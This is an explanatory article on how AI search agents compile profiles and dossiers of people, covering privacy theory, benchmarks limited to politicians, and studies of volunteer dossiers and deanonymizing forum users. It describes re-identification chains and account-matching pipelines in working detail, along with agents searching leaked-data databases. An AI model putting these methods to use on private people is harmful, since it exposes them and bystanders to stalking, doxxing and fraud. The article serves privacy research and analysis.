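# Privacy risks of AI agents that profile people, and benchmarks limited to public officials

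## Background: why scattered public facts used to protect people

AI agents that profile people search the web for a named person, read what they find and write an account of that person's life, called a profile, or a dossier if it is long and intrusive. The agents work mostly with information that anyone could look up, so the privacy risk comes from gathering it in one place. Researchers need real people to test how well the agents do this, and some have responded to the risk by testing only on public officials, people who hold or have held a government post.

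Most public facts about an ordinary person are harmless on their own. An employer's website gives a job title, a running club posts finishing times, a county office records the sale of a house, and a cousin uploads wedding photographs. Someone who collected all of these would know where that person lives, who their relatives are and roughly when the house is empty. Hardly anyone did, because the work took a skilled person hours or days. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) argues that cost has always protected privacy online, because the average person was never worth the expense of an investigation. The paper's agent answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at about one-eighteenth of the price.

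Lawyers and philosophers described this kind of protection long before language models existed, and researchers who study the new agents still use their vocabulary.

### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the protection people have because public facts about them are scattered and hard to gather. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Records on the Internet* describes court papers kept in a back room, which people can read only by visiting the courthouse and asking a clerk to fetch them. A neighbour curious about a couple's divorce could read the file, but few would give up a morning to do so.

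The Society of American Archivists traces the term to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). The FBI compiles "rap sheets" on millions of people, listing their arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, requested Charles Medico's rap sheet under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that gives anyone the right to ask for federal records. The Pennsylvania Crime Commission had described the Medico family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised-crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through an improper arrangement with a corrupt congressman. The journalists sought only entries that were already on public record somewhere.

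An appeals court sided with them because the information had originally come from public records. The Supreme Court reversed, and all nine justices agreed on the result. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), written to guide federal agencies, explains the reasoning. If the entries had been "freely available", nobody would have needed the Act to get them. A rap sheet compiled facts that were otherwise hard to obtain, and the Court found a strong privacy interest in keeping such a compilation closed. The justices weighed that interest against the purpose of the Act, which is to show citizens what their government is doing. A list of one private citizen's arrests reveals almost nothing about that. The Court accepted that the public had some interest in the criminal history of a man with alleged improper dealings with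 officials, but ruled that the Act was not meant to serve that kind of interest.

So the founding case drew a line between private citizens and the conduct of government. But the ruling governs only what a federal agency must hand over, and it stopped nobody from going from courthouse to courthouse to collect records. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* notes that the CBS correspondent could have got arrest information from local courts. Outside the FBI's files, Medico's record stayed obscure only because finding it took travel and clerks' time, and no law guaranteed that it always would.

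The effort of gathering scattered public facts used to protect people. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, observed that having to travel to an office and copy records by hand had created "de facto protection", and that computerised records were now much more thoroughly public than before. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, apply the same idea to people who post under pseudonyms. Those people relied on the assumption that unmasking them was possible in theory but impractical to do broadly, and the researchers conclude from their experiments that this no longer holds.

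### Aggregation

The ease of gathering facts matters more because harmless facts can become harmful when combined. Aggregation means joining such facts so that together they reveal something none of them shows alone. *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2005) treats aggregation as a privacy problem in its own right, because many facts together begin to form a portrait of a person even when each reveals little.

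In the study by Paleka and colleagues, an agent's dossier on one volunteer dated an earlier relationship to 2017–2019 and suggested that the relationship with the volunteer's current partner might have begun in 2017. Either date could have come from an anniversary post, but together they pointed to an affair. The volunteer confirmed the affair and had thought it was well hidden.

This differs from Medico's case. An arrest is damaging by itself, and a rap sheet saves the reader the work of finding several. Neither of the volunteer's dates was damaging by itself, so a rule that protected only sensitive facts from profilers would not have applied until somebody put the two together.

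Aggregation can also supply a name. Working out who is behind a pseudonym, or behind a record with the name removed, is re-identification, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, give a worked example:

1. A user posts a screenshot of an email accepting a paper at a computer-security conference, with the personal details masked, and mentions that it is their first paper.
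2. In another post the same user praises the food near campus. The platform displays the region that the post came from, which gives away the city.
3. A web search shows that the city has only one university.
4. The conference publishes its accepted papers with titles, affiliations and the order of authors. The agent looks there for a first author from that university, and finds the name.

The user had deliberately masked the screenshot. The inference still depends on luck at each step, since a city with three universities, or a university with several first authors at the conference, would have left the agent with several candidates. But an agent can try many chains of inference at little expense. Chen and colleagues built an agent that usually starts from a name and an affiliation. They report that it produces profiles with over 90% factual accuracy, each within ten minutes and for less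 than $3, so profiling a thousand people would cost under $3,000.

Companies were aggregating personal data long before this. In April 1990, the software firm Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM with details of about 120 million people in the United States, including address, marital status, income and likely purchases. As Nissenbaum recounts, some 30,000 letters of protest followed, and the companies cancelled the product in January 1991. Their executives blamed bad publicity and public misunderstanding, and maintained that the product would not have violated anyone's privacy. Nissenbaum was concerned that the protesters had won without agreement on what the companies had done wrong, so the outcome did not settle whether similar databases would be acceptable.

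### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, starts from the setting in which people share information. A patient describes symptoms to a doctor, a parent discusses a child's troubles with a teacher, a borrower shows a bank their finances, and none of them feels exposed. Each setting has norms, often unspoken, about what information belongs there and where it may go next. Contextual integrity means that people keep to those norms. Nissenbaum uses it to test whether a practice respects privacy, even when the information is neither secret nor intimate.

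A supermarket learns what a shopper buys when the shopper pays. If it then sells that list to a company that markets magazine subscriptions, it reveals no secret, since the cashier and the whole queue saw the basket. Chen and colleagues use the theory's five features of an information flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. Here the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the recipient and the terms change without the shopper's agreement.

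Some shifts of this kind have caused far worse harm than junk mail. The man who murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer had traced her through records the state collected to license drivers. People were angry about both the murder and how he had found her, and Congress later restricted the sale of such records.

Philosophers have objected that all this stretches the word "privacy" too far. William Parent held that calling a fact private is paradoxical once it has appeared in a newspaper or any other public document. Nissenbaum replies that a theory so far from how people use the word is unhelpful. She concedes that indignation alone proves little, and that if the norms were only convention, they would shift as people got used to surveillance. To answer this, she borrows the philosopher James Rachels's argument that people make a friendship different from a job partly by choosing who knows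 what about them, so norms about information protect something valuable. Her reply is persuasive for doctors and employers, where everyone knows the norms. It is less useful for a program that reads the whole open web, for which no settled norms exist, and Nissenbaum admitted in 1998 that she had no ready theory of what contexts exist and what each requires.

Even so, the idea helps somewhat with the question of officials. Voters are supposed to know which offices a minister has held, so sharing a list of them follows the norms for that information. Different norms apply to the names of the minister's children, whatever page they appear on.

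### Agents, benchmarks and the people they cover

A search agent is a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) that issues its own web queries, reads the results and decides what to look for next. An ordinary search engine returns links and leaves the reading to the user. A search agent also does the reading, which was the laborious part of an investigation and the part that practical obscurity depended on.

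A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with reference answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. When the task is to find facts about people, the benchmark's designers must choose which people and which facts to include.

"Public official" is a narrower term than "public figure". A public figure is anyone whose role or conduct gives the public a recognised interest in them, so film stars and heads of large companies count, as does every official. Courts have their own tests for who is an official. A private person is anyone who is not a public figure in the matter at hand. The Supreme Court, for example, treated Medico as a private citizen despite the allegations about the congressman. A bystander is someone who appears in the collected material without being its subject, such as a politician's sister or a former colleague quoted in a news story.

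### PolitNuggets and its reasons for covering only officials

*PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) is a benchmark, published in May 2026, in which search agents write the biographies of 400 politicians. Half are members of the US Congress. The other half are cabinet politicians from other countries, whom Zhu drew at random from WhoGov, a dataset of more than 58,000 cabinet members since 1966. The biographies cover posts, party roles, education and relatives, and together contain over 10,000 facts. Zhu built the reference answers from facts the agents found, keeping those that a separate language model confirmed against the passages the agents had saved.

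The main score counts only facts missing from the person's Wikipedia page, so an agent earns credit for searching further. In Zhu's example, an agent researching Erik Solheim, a former Norwegian environment minister, had most of his career early on but lacked his first schools. It searched in Norwegian for his name together with the Oslo neighbourhood where he grew up, and found both schools in a newspaper's fact box. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent overcomes practical obscurity, using people whose careers the public is entitled to know about. Over the whole project, including development, Zhu ran about 300,000 searches for roughly $300.

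Zhu writes that the techniques "could in principle be repurposed to profile private individuals", so he restricts the benchmark to public officials, whose careers are a matter of public record. He also warns that a biography written by a model may contain errors that harm its subject if people repeat them. To address this, he scores only facts supported by evidence and publishes saved copies of the web pages the agents read, so that anyone can check a claim against its source. The saved copies also let other researchers repeat the evaluation after the live web has changed. He has also made the reference facts and the agent's code public.

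His ethics statement says that the project does not intentionally disclose private or sensitive information "beyond what is already publicly available". That is close to Parent's position, and both aggregation and contextual integrity give reason to doubt that this is enough. Restricting the benchmark to officials also resolves less of the privacy concern than it appears to, because the restriction applies only to the subject of each biography. The published case study on Solheim names his parents, former wife, wife and four children, who are all bystanders, and the benchmark counts those names as correct answers.

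Zhu's choices leave three questions open. How great is the risk that someone will use these techniques on a private person, given what agents can find about ordinary people and what the agents' developers allow? What does limiting a benchmark to officials achieve when the method and code are public? And what may a researcher publish when the saved pages that let readers check a claim also preserve details about bystanders that the original website may later remove?

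## How a search agent assembles a profile of a person

A search agent builds a profile in a loop. It starts from a few facts about a person, writes queries and chooses which results to open. It checks that each page is about the right person, then extracts and stores facts. It then identifies what is still missing and searches again, repeating the process until it reaches a limit.

Two systems from May 2026 run this loop on very different people. The agent in Zhu's PolitNuggets writes biographies of politicians. Chen and colleagues' agent, IcebergExplorer, simulates a stranger who wants to learn as much as possible about someone.

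### Two designs, one loop

Zhu splits the work between three language-model roles and a store called the Archive. The Supervisor keeps a running summary and a list of gaps, and assigns one task at a time. The Searcher runs queries, reads pages and saves useful passages in the Archive, each with a link to its source. After the search, the Coder turns the Supervisor's report and the archived passages into a structured record. IcebergExplorer has no named roles, but it covers the same jobs by repeatedly calling a language model with different instructions.

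| | PolitNuggets agent | IcebergExplorer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting facts | Name, country and office, sometimes with the Wikipedia page | Name and affiliation |
| Store | Source passages and a running summary | A list of facts, revised as evidence arrives |
| Limit | Three tries per gap, 100 model calls in all | Five rounds |
| Output | Dated record of posts, party roles, schools and relatives | Broad portrait, including habits and relationships |

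Both teams also write down what the agent should maximise. For Zhu, G is the set of true facts about a politician, W is the part of G that Wikipedia already covers, and P is what the agent reports. The goal is:

maximise E[Recall(P, G \ W)], with total search cost ≤ C

Recall is the share of existing facts that the agent finds, G \ W is the set of facts that Wikipedia lacks, E is the expected value and C is the budget. Chen and colleagues maximise |K ∩ G|, the number of true facts in the agent's collection K. Their formula has no budget, although the program does.

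The stated goal in both cases is coverage, and neither formula includes a penalty for false statements. Zhu does penalise errors later, in the scoring, though, and Chen and colleagues define a perfect system as one that collects only true facts.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a third system, AutoProfiler, which works in much the same way but starts from the public posts of one pseudonymous account instead of a name. A Strategist plans, a Retriever fetches posts in batches of ten, an Extractor infers personal details from them, and a Summarizer merges those details into the existing profile and resolves contradictions. The Strategist then requests another batch or finishes.

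Du and colleagues tested what the extra roles contribute. They masked the names and places in tweets by well-known people, had the system profile each person, and asked GPT-4 to name the person from the profile. GPT-4 succeeded 72% of the time when the Extractor worked alone and 92% with all four roles. Because GPT-4 already knew of these people, the results support dividing up the work but are little evidence of how easily an unknown person could be identified.

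### Starting facts and queries

The agent takes the words for its first queries from the starting facts, then checks later pages against them. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the PolitNuggets design in more detail, calls such facts identity anchors. They are the person's full name, other spellings of it, birth year, nationality and known offices.

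An agent can manage with few starting facts. When Zhu removed the Wikipedia page, the Grok 4 Fast model averaged 14.5 search steps per politician instead of 11.2, and its accuracy hardly changed. A wrong starting fact is more serious than a missing one. IcebergExplorer passes its starting facts to the model at nearly every later stage to keep the search from drifting, so an outdated employer would distort the search queries, the filtering and the identity check.

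After the first round of searches, the agent writes new queries based on everything it has found and its assessment of what is missing. In PolitNuggets, the Supervisor specifies what information it needs, and the Searcher decides how to look for it. The first searches on Erik Solheim, the Norwegian politician from the earlier example, left the years 1985 to 1987 unexplained. The Supervisor made filling that gap a task, and the next searches found that he had worked as a consultant for a disability organisation.

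An agent needs more than one round of searching to assemble a profile. Zhu and colleagues point out that it often cannot tell which document matters until an earlier one has supplied a name, a date or an institution. This makes the process fragile, because a mistaken fact from one round becomes a search term in the next. Agents also repeat themselves, so IcebergExplorer gives the query writer its previous queries, and the Supervisor counts its attempts to fill each gap.

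### Choosing pages and recognising the right person

A search returns far more than an agent can usefully read. Zhu and colleagues document one run on the Luxembourg diplomat Jean-Paul Senninger in which seven searches returned 95 results. The agent opened 17 pages and archived 12.

IcebergExplorer first filters search results using the short extract shown under each link. A language model scores the extract for relevance to the person, novelty compared with what the agent already knows, and the likely value of the full page. The agent opens the page if the three scores add up to at least 1.8. This takes little computation, but the extract may omit important information. The novelty score also counts against a page that confirms a known fact, even though a second source could expose an error in the first.

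Next, the agent decides whether the page it opened is about the right person. IcebergExplorer extracts the passages that seem relevant, compares them with its starting facts and everything it has collected, and keeps them if its confidence reaches 0.6. The output is a yes or no, and a wrong yes adds someone else's information to the profile.

When a search agent confuses two people, the usual cause is a shared name. Zhu and colleagues describe a Greek diplomat, ambassador to the United States from 2012 to 2016, who has the same name as a condensed-matter physicist. A plain search for the name prominently returned the physicist. The agent told the two apart by the diplomat's middle initial, birthplace, law degree and sequence of postings. It ran 20 rounds of searches, which returned 245 results, and kept 25 sources, none of them about the physicist.

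An ambassador is relatively easy to distinguish from a physicist of the same name, because the ambassador's postings have official dates and look nothing like the physicist's publications. Two people with the same name, trade and city would be much harder to separate, and a private person seldom has a published list of appointments to check against. Tests on officials therefore probably understate how often an agent would confuse ordinary people.

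The mistake can also lead to more mistakes of the same kind. Suppose an agent is profiling a plumber, finds a local news item about another plumber of the same name who went bankrupt, and adds the bankruptcy to the profile. Other pages about the bankrupt man now match the profile better, and the agent has a reason to search for more. A reader of the finished profile would see several sources that agree with each other but are all about the wrong man.

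Du and colleagues tested a mild form of this contamination by replacing 10% of each user's comments in a synthetic dataset with comments by other users. AutoProfiler's accuracy dropped only slightly. But comments from random strangers tend to clash with the rest of a profile, which helps the Summarizer catch them. Pages about a single namesake may be harder to catch because they agree with one another.

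### Extracting and storing facts

Extraction turns an accepted page into separate facts, such as a job with its employer and dates. A model that misreads pages at this step cannot make up for it by searching more. Zhu found that a model's skill at extracting facts from short, clean passages strongly predicted how well it did as an agent.

At this stage, the agent sometimes adds information that no source supports. In the Senninger run, it found evidence of his ties to a political party and added "Loyalist" to his party record as though it were a position. No source gave him such a post, and Zhu and colleagues counted the entry as an error. The required output format can encourage such additions. Zhu and colleagues instruct the agent to produce a career history without gaps and to enter years out of work as "Unemployed". An agent that finds nothing for 1991 may then report that the person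 had no job that year, even though a lack of search results doesn't show that.

The Archive keeps the original passages. When Zhu tested a version without it, in which the Supervisor had only the Searcher's summaries, F1 fell by about 0.05. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision (the share of reported facts that are correct). Summaries lose detail, and without the passages the agent missed connections between facts or invented them.

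Keeping more text can make the results worse. Zhu and colleagues gave the same Coder either selected passages, about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) per person, or the full pages containing those passages, about 300,000 tokens. The passages raised F1 by 8.5 percentage points over a Coder that used Wikipedia alone, while the full pages raised it by only 3.7.

IcebergExplorer keeps a list of facts and adds, updates or deletes entries as it finds new evidence. This lets a new job replace the previous one, but it also means that a page about a namesake can overwrite a correct entry. An archive of passages would still hold the evidence for the old entry, so a person checking the profile could see what had happened.

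### Inference across sources

Chen and colleagues sort what an agent learns into three tiers, according to how much work it takes to find:

- **Stated** information appears openly on a page, such as an email address or a link to a professional profile. A keyword search can find it.
- **Inferred** information follows from the context of a single source. In an example they take from earlier research, a blogger complains about always waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and a language model concludes that the blogger lives in Melbourne.
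- **Aggregated** information emerges only when the agent combines several sources, as with the masked acceptance email described earlier.

The tiers describe how an agent learns a fact, so the same fact can fall into any of them. A home address is stated if a company register prints it and aggregated if the agent pieces it together from photographs and a delivery complaint. Removing the address from every page therefore blocks only one of the three routes to it. Chen and colleagues asked 60 people, recruited through institutional mailing lists and academic networks, to rate the invasion of privacy in six scenarios. The ratings rose with each tier.

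IcebergExplorer collects each tier of information at a different stage of its loop. The agent picks up stated facts when it matches a page to the person, and inferred facts when it processes that page. At the end of each round, it reviews everything it has collected for aggregated information. It then uses its conclusions as context for the next round. This is powerful but risky, because a guess about someone's income can affect how the agent reads the next page.

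PolitNuggets also reasons across sources, but mainly to plan searches. The Supervisor compares dates from different pages to find gaps, and the Coder may use only what the evidence supports. This narrower use of reasoning is the largest difference between the two designs, and it exists because the teams wanted different outputs. A political scientist needs dated career posts that someone can verify, while a stranger building a dossier would also want to know what those posts suggest about the person's routine or wealth.

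### How a few facts narrow to one person

In re-identification, each new fact shortens the list of people who could be behind a pseudonym. Suppose a pseudonymous writer lives in a city of 400,000 people and has let slip three facts: an occupation held by 1 resident in 500, a graduation year shared by 1 in 40, and membership of a club joined by 1 in 50.

1. The occupation leaves 400,000 ÷ 500 = 800 people.
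2. The graduation year leaves 800 ÷ 40 = 20.
3. The club leaves 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4.

None of the three facts is unusual, but only one person in a million matches all three, and the city has fewer than half a million people.

The writer fits all three facts, so 0.4 is roughly the expected number of *other* residents who also fit. The chance that nobody else does is about e^−0.4, or 67%. In the remaining third of such cases, the agent would have at least two candidates and would need another fact to choose between them.

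The calculation also assumes that the facts are independent, meaning that each is as common among the people still on the list as in the whole city. Facts about a real person are rarely independent. Suppose the writer is a social worker, and the city council hired heavily from one year's graduates. Perhaps 1 social worker in 10 has that graduation year, which leaves 80 people instead of 20. If the club is the council's running club, 1 in 4 of those 80 might belong, which leaves 20 people instead of 0.4. The simple multiplication gives an estimate 50 times too low, and an agent that relied on it could accept the first match it found while 19 other people were still possible.

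Dependence can also make the writer easier to identify. If the club is an expensive sailing club that hardly any social workers join, the expected number of other matches is well below the 0.4 obtained by multiplication.

A single wrong fact does more damage than either. If the agent has the wrong graduation year, it eliminates the real writer at the second step. On the original figures, there is still about a one-in-three chance that at least one other resident fits everything the agent believes. The agent may then name someone who did not write the posts.

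Du and colleagues did this kind of narrowing with real accounts. They took the ten Reddit users with the most identifying profiles and applied a professional-networking site's search filters. They did this by hand because they had left automatic unmasking out of AutoProfiler on ethical grounds. Each search left fewer than five candidates. For one user, filtering by location, occupation, education and gender left a single person, whose age and language also matched.

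These were the easiest ten of the users the researchers studied. The site lists only people who have joined it, so the search would miss anyone else who fits the description but has no account there. The researchers had no contact with the users, so nobody confirmed the match. The result is good evidence that ordinary details can narrow a large group to a few candidates, but weaker evidence that the final candidate was the right person.

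### When the agent stops

An agent cannot confirm that a profile is complete, because it cannot count the facts it has not found, so it needs a rule for when to stop searching. In PolitNuggets, the Supervisor can end the search when the remaining gaps seem minor. If it does not, the search stops at the fixed limits. Zhu had to drop GPT-5-mini from the comparison because it often repeated the same searches until it ran out of turns.

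Stopping too soon is harder to notice because a short profile can look finished. The agent missed the posts Senninger held in his party's youth wing in 1978 and 1982, and so did the best of the three human researchers to whom Zhu and colleagues gave the same task. The agent and that researcher each recovered 19 of the 24 known facts, at least in part, but the agent took about 25 minutes and the researcher took at least seven hours.

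Zhu and colleagues expect an agent with a fixed budget to miss facts like these, because few other facts lead to them. That makes them the best-protected facts about someone who hopes to stay obscure, but the agent's operator can raise the budget or switch to a stronger model. When Zhu and colleagues rebuilt the system with GPT-5.5, recall rose by 12.6 percentage points over the Grok version, at about forty times the cost, or roughly $6 a person. Precision fell by 7.9 points, so the fuller biographies also contained a larger share of unsupported claims.

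## What tests on private persons have found

Official records rarely exist to check a private person's profile against, and often only that person can say whether it has their relationships or past addresses right. In the most informative tests, volunteers therefore checked what an agent wrote about them. In others, researchers removed the name from a real person's online posts and measured how often an agent could recover it. In both kinds of test, agents found a great deal at little expense. They also made mistakes, and many of the people they researched were easier to investigate than average.

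### Dossiers that volunteers checked

The fullest evidence comes from a study by Paleka and colleagues, published on 1 December 2026. Their agent starts with a name and enough detail to distinguish the person from others who share it. In *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a report on the study for the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) says the agent could search social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases. Some of those databases hold information from past data leaks. Anyone can query them, but the people listed never chose to publish that information, so the agent could search more than what people had posted about themselves.

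The agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire, rating its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% saw at least one fact that they had thought extremely hard to find. The median number of surprising findings was 11.

The agent worked out one volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, which combined an abbreviation of the street name with the house number. "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet", the volunteer said. Another dossier linked a volunteer to her father, a colonel, a connection neither had ever mentioned publicly. A third described how a volunteer's father had disappeared from the family home, something most of the volunteer's friends did not know.

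Some of these findings concern bystanders as well as volunteers. Antipov mentions a dossier that included information about a volunteer's relative in a psychiatric institution. The volunteer had agreed to be investigated, but that consent did not cover the relative.

Besides ordinary web searches, the agent guessed the names of unlisted sections of a website until it found one, and it inferred time zones from Git commits, which are time-stamped records of changes to code. These methods work only on people who run a website or publish code. The agent would have less information about someone who does neither, though relatives and acquaintances might still have posted about them.

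The accuracy rating is an overall impression, so a score of 8 out of 10 does not necessarily mean that the volunteer found 80% of the statements true. About 50 volunteers did not complete the questionnaire, and it is not known whether they were bored, busy or upset by what they read. People with a dangerous secret were unlikely to volunteer, so the study may understate how much harm a dossier can do. People who guard their privacy closely were probably just as unlikely to volunteer, and an agent would find less about them.

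Even in this willing group, 27% thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report on the study by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, adds that 42% thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, while 14% said they should usually help.

### The comparison with professional investigators

Paleka and colleagues also hired three private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent answered the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, including ones about family ties, relationships and where the person lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

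| | Average cost per person investigated | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, after about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The claim that the agent is 18 times cheaper comes from dividing $284 by $16. With the larger budget, the agent still cost a quarter as much as an investigator and answered many more questions. It found answers to 15 questions that none of the three investigators could answer.

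The 88 questions concern only seven people, or about a dozen questions each. If one volunteer has a rare name and a family that shares a lot of information, every question about that person becomes easier. Seven different volunteers could have produced a noticeably different gap between 55% and 78%. The difference in cost is more robust. Even if the agent had needed five times as much money to match the investigators, it would have spent $80, less than a third of what they cost.

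The investigators also could not interview witnesses, visit places or consult some offline sources. An investigator who can talk to neighbours may learn things that no search agent will find, so the test does not show that the agent could replace an investigator. It does cover the kind of investigation that matters for mass profiling, because nobody would send an investigator to visit a thousand homes.

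The volunteers estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours, not four, to produce a comparable dossier, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. 爱范儿 multiplies the 30 hours by the investigators' rate to get about $2,200, or 22 times the cost of the agent's dossier. That is close to the ratio from the direct comparison, but it is weaker evidence because most people have little idea how long an investigation takes.

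### Shorter profiles for under $3

Chen and colleagues tested a much cheaper agent, IcebergExplorer, on two groups of 30 people. The first group consisted of randomly chosen first authors of papers at a computer-science conference, who were contacted for their consent. Two annotators checked the facts the agent reported. For comparison, three doctoral students in computer science did the same task by hand.

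The second group were volunteers with a wider range of ages and occupations, and they checked their own profiles.

| Who or what built the profile | People profiled | Time per person | Facts per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Authors | 21 minutes | 95.93 | 93.05% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | Authors | 5 minutes | 70.32 | 92.44% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | Authors | 14 minutes | 100.70 | 79.21% |
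| Doctoral students | Authors | 18 minutes | 15.40 | 100% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | Volunteers | 6 minutes | 67.83 | 92.33% |

The paper's abstract combines figures from different runs when it reports over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3. The price is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes per person. GPT-4o finished within 10 minutes and was similarly accurate, but it found fewer facts and declined the task for 30% of the authors. The price seems accurate, because Gemini processed about 565,000 tokens per person. At the rates Chen and colleagues quote, these would have cost $2.83 even if they had all been output tokens, which cost more than input tokens.

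The comparison with doctoral students is much weaker than the one with private investigators. Chen and colleagues call the students "human experts", but they were not investigators, and they spent an average of 18 minutes on each author. They reported few facts and got all of them right. Anyone who copied out an author's full publication list would soon have more than 15 facts, so the difference in the number of facts partly reflects how long a person is willing to keep going. The count also treats a conference prize the same as a home address, and the agent's largest categories of facts were accomplishments and online presence.

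Accuracy in this study means the share of reported facts that were correct. The researchers checked only what the agent reported and had no separate list of everything it could have found, so the results do not show how much it missed. Average accuracy also does not show how many mistakes a profile contains. The GPT-4.1 profiles of authors contained about 21 wrong facts each, and accuracy ranged from 21% to 100% across categories of information.

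Conference authors are unusually easy to research because universities and publishers post their names, affiliations and work. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, to see how much an agent could find in the worst case. About half the participants in the volunteer study were also scholars, so that study gives some evidence about people in other occupations, but little about people no employer or university has ever written about.

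GPT-4.1 scored 79% on the authors and 92% on the volunteers, even though the authors should have been easier to profile. This may be because annotators, who checked the authors' profiles, needed evidence before accepting a fact, while volunteers checked their own and already knew whether a guess about their commute was right. Only 70% of the web links in the volunteers' profiles passed the check, compared with more than 99% for the authors, so an outsider would have had trouble verifying the volunteers' profiles even where the facts were correct.

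One profile is a clear case of aggregation. The volunteer had a public account about hobbies. Weekday posts were tagged at cafés near a workplace in one city, and weekend posts were tagged in another city. The volunteer also regularly reviewed expensive restaurants in both. From these posts, the agent worked out the weekly commute, the location of the family home and roughly how much money the volunteer had to spend. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was deeply shocked.

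Chen and colleagues then tested whether such profiles would help someone influence their subjects. They generated job offers, product recommendations and post titles, half using the agent's findings and half without knowledge of the person. Each volunteer chose the more appealing versions without knowing which were which. Volunteers preferred the profile-based versions in 90% of the comparisons for jobs and about 87% for products and titles. These preferences don't show that the volunteers would fall for a fraud, but a fraudster also needs a message that appeals to its recipient.

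### Putting names to anonymous accounts

In the tests above, the agent knew whom it was investigating. Lermen and colleagues instead gave their agent a description of an unnamed person and asked it to identify them. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they could verify because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts, removing names, usernames and personal links but keeping details such as employers and interests. The agent then searched the web for a match.

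The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it identified 25% to 52% of the users, and 72% to 90% of its answers were correct.

People who link their forum account to their professional profile are not trying very hard to stay anonymous, and removing the link afterwards leaves the other clues they felt free to give. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these accounts are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones, so the 67% figure is best read as a result for careless users.

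One experiment did involve people who expected anonymity. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on 33 of them who had talked about their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those identifications correct after comparing the interviews with the scientists' public profiles by hand. They say that nobody can fully verify the result. Scientists who describe a finished project have probably published a paper about it, so they are easier to match to a public document than a nurse or a bus driver describing a day at work would be.

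#### Searching a large set of candidates

The researchers also built a system for a different situation, in which someone has a person's LinkedIn profile and wants to find their account among many others. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. A program converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and picks the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
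3. A model chooses the best match among the 100, or none.
4. A stronger model compares the match with the profile and states how confident it is. The system reports the match only if the confidence is high enough.

At a confidence threshold where 90% of the reported matches were correct, the system found 68.3% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. At a stricter threshold, where 99% were correct, it found 45.1%. An older statistical method, which the researchers adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings, found 0.1%.

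Recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. Lermen and colleagues project that it would still be about 45% at 90% precision with a million candidates, extrapolating from a set less than a tenth of that size.

How much a person has written matters more. In another experiment, the researchers split the posts of Reddit users who discussed films in several communities into two profiles per user, then tried to match the halves using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose two halves had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. An account that posts rarely and on a single subject still has considerable protection, but long-standing accounts lose it gradually as posts accumulate, even if no single post identifies the owner.

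#### When most people have no match

In the LinkedIn experiment, every person had an account somewhere among the candidates. Someone searching for the owner of a real anonymous account cannot count on that, and the possibility that there is nothing to find makes a match less trustworthy. Lermen and colleagues express this as:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match among the candidates. Of those people, the system matches a share T correctly and a share M to the wrong account. F is the share of people without a match whom the system matches to an account anyway.

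Suppose T is 50%, M is 2% and F is 3%. If everyone has a match, precision is 0.50 / 0.52, or 96%. If only one person in ten has a match, the same system's precision falls to 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.002 + 0.027), or 63%. If one in a hundred does, precision is about 14%, which means about six out of seven reported matches are wrong.

An operator can reduce false matches by reporting only the most confident ones. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their method could still identify about 9% of matchable people at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That would require falsely matching no more than about one unmatched person in a million. They tested 5,000 unmatched people, far too few to measure an error rate that low. Their results support the claim that some people remain identifiable when matches are uncommon, but the 9% estimate is close to a guess.

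Location records raise the same problem, even for people who have written nothing. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of people in a mobile-phone dataset. Singling out a record does not reveal the person's name, and a skilled analyst used to have to work out who lived and worked at those places. Agents can now do this too, by searching the web and public records for people who fit the coordinates.

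### Attempts to mislead the agents

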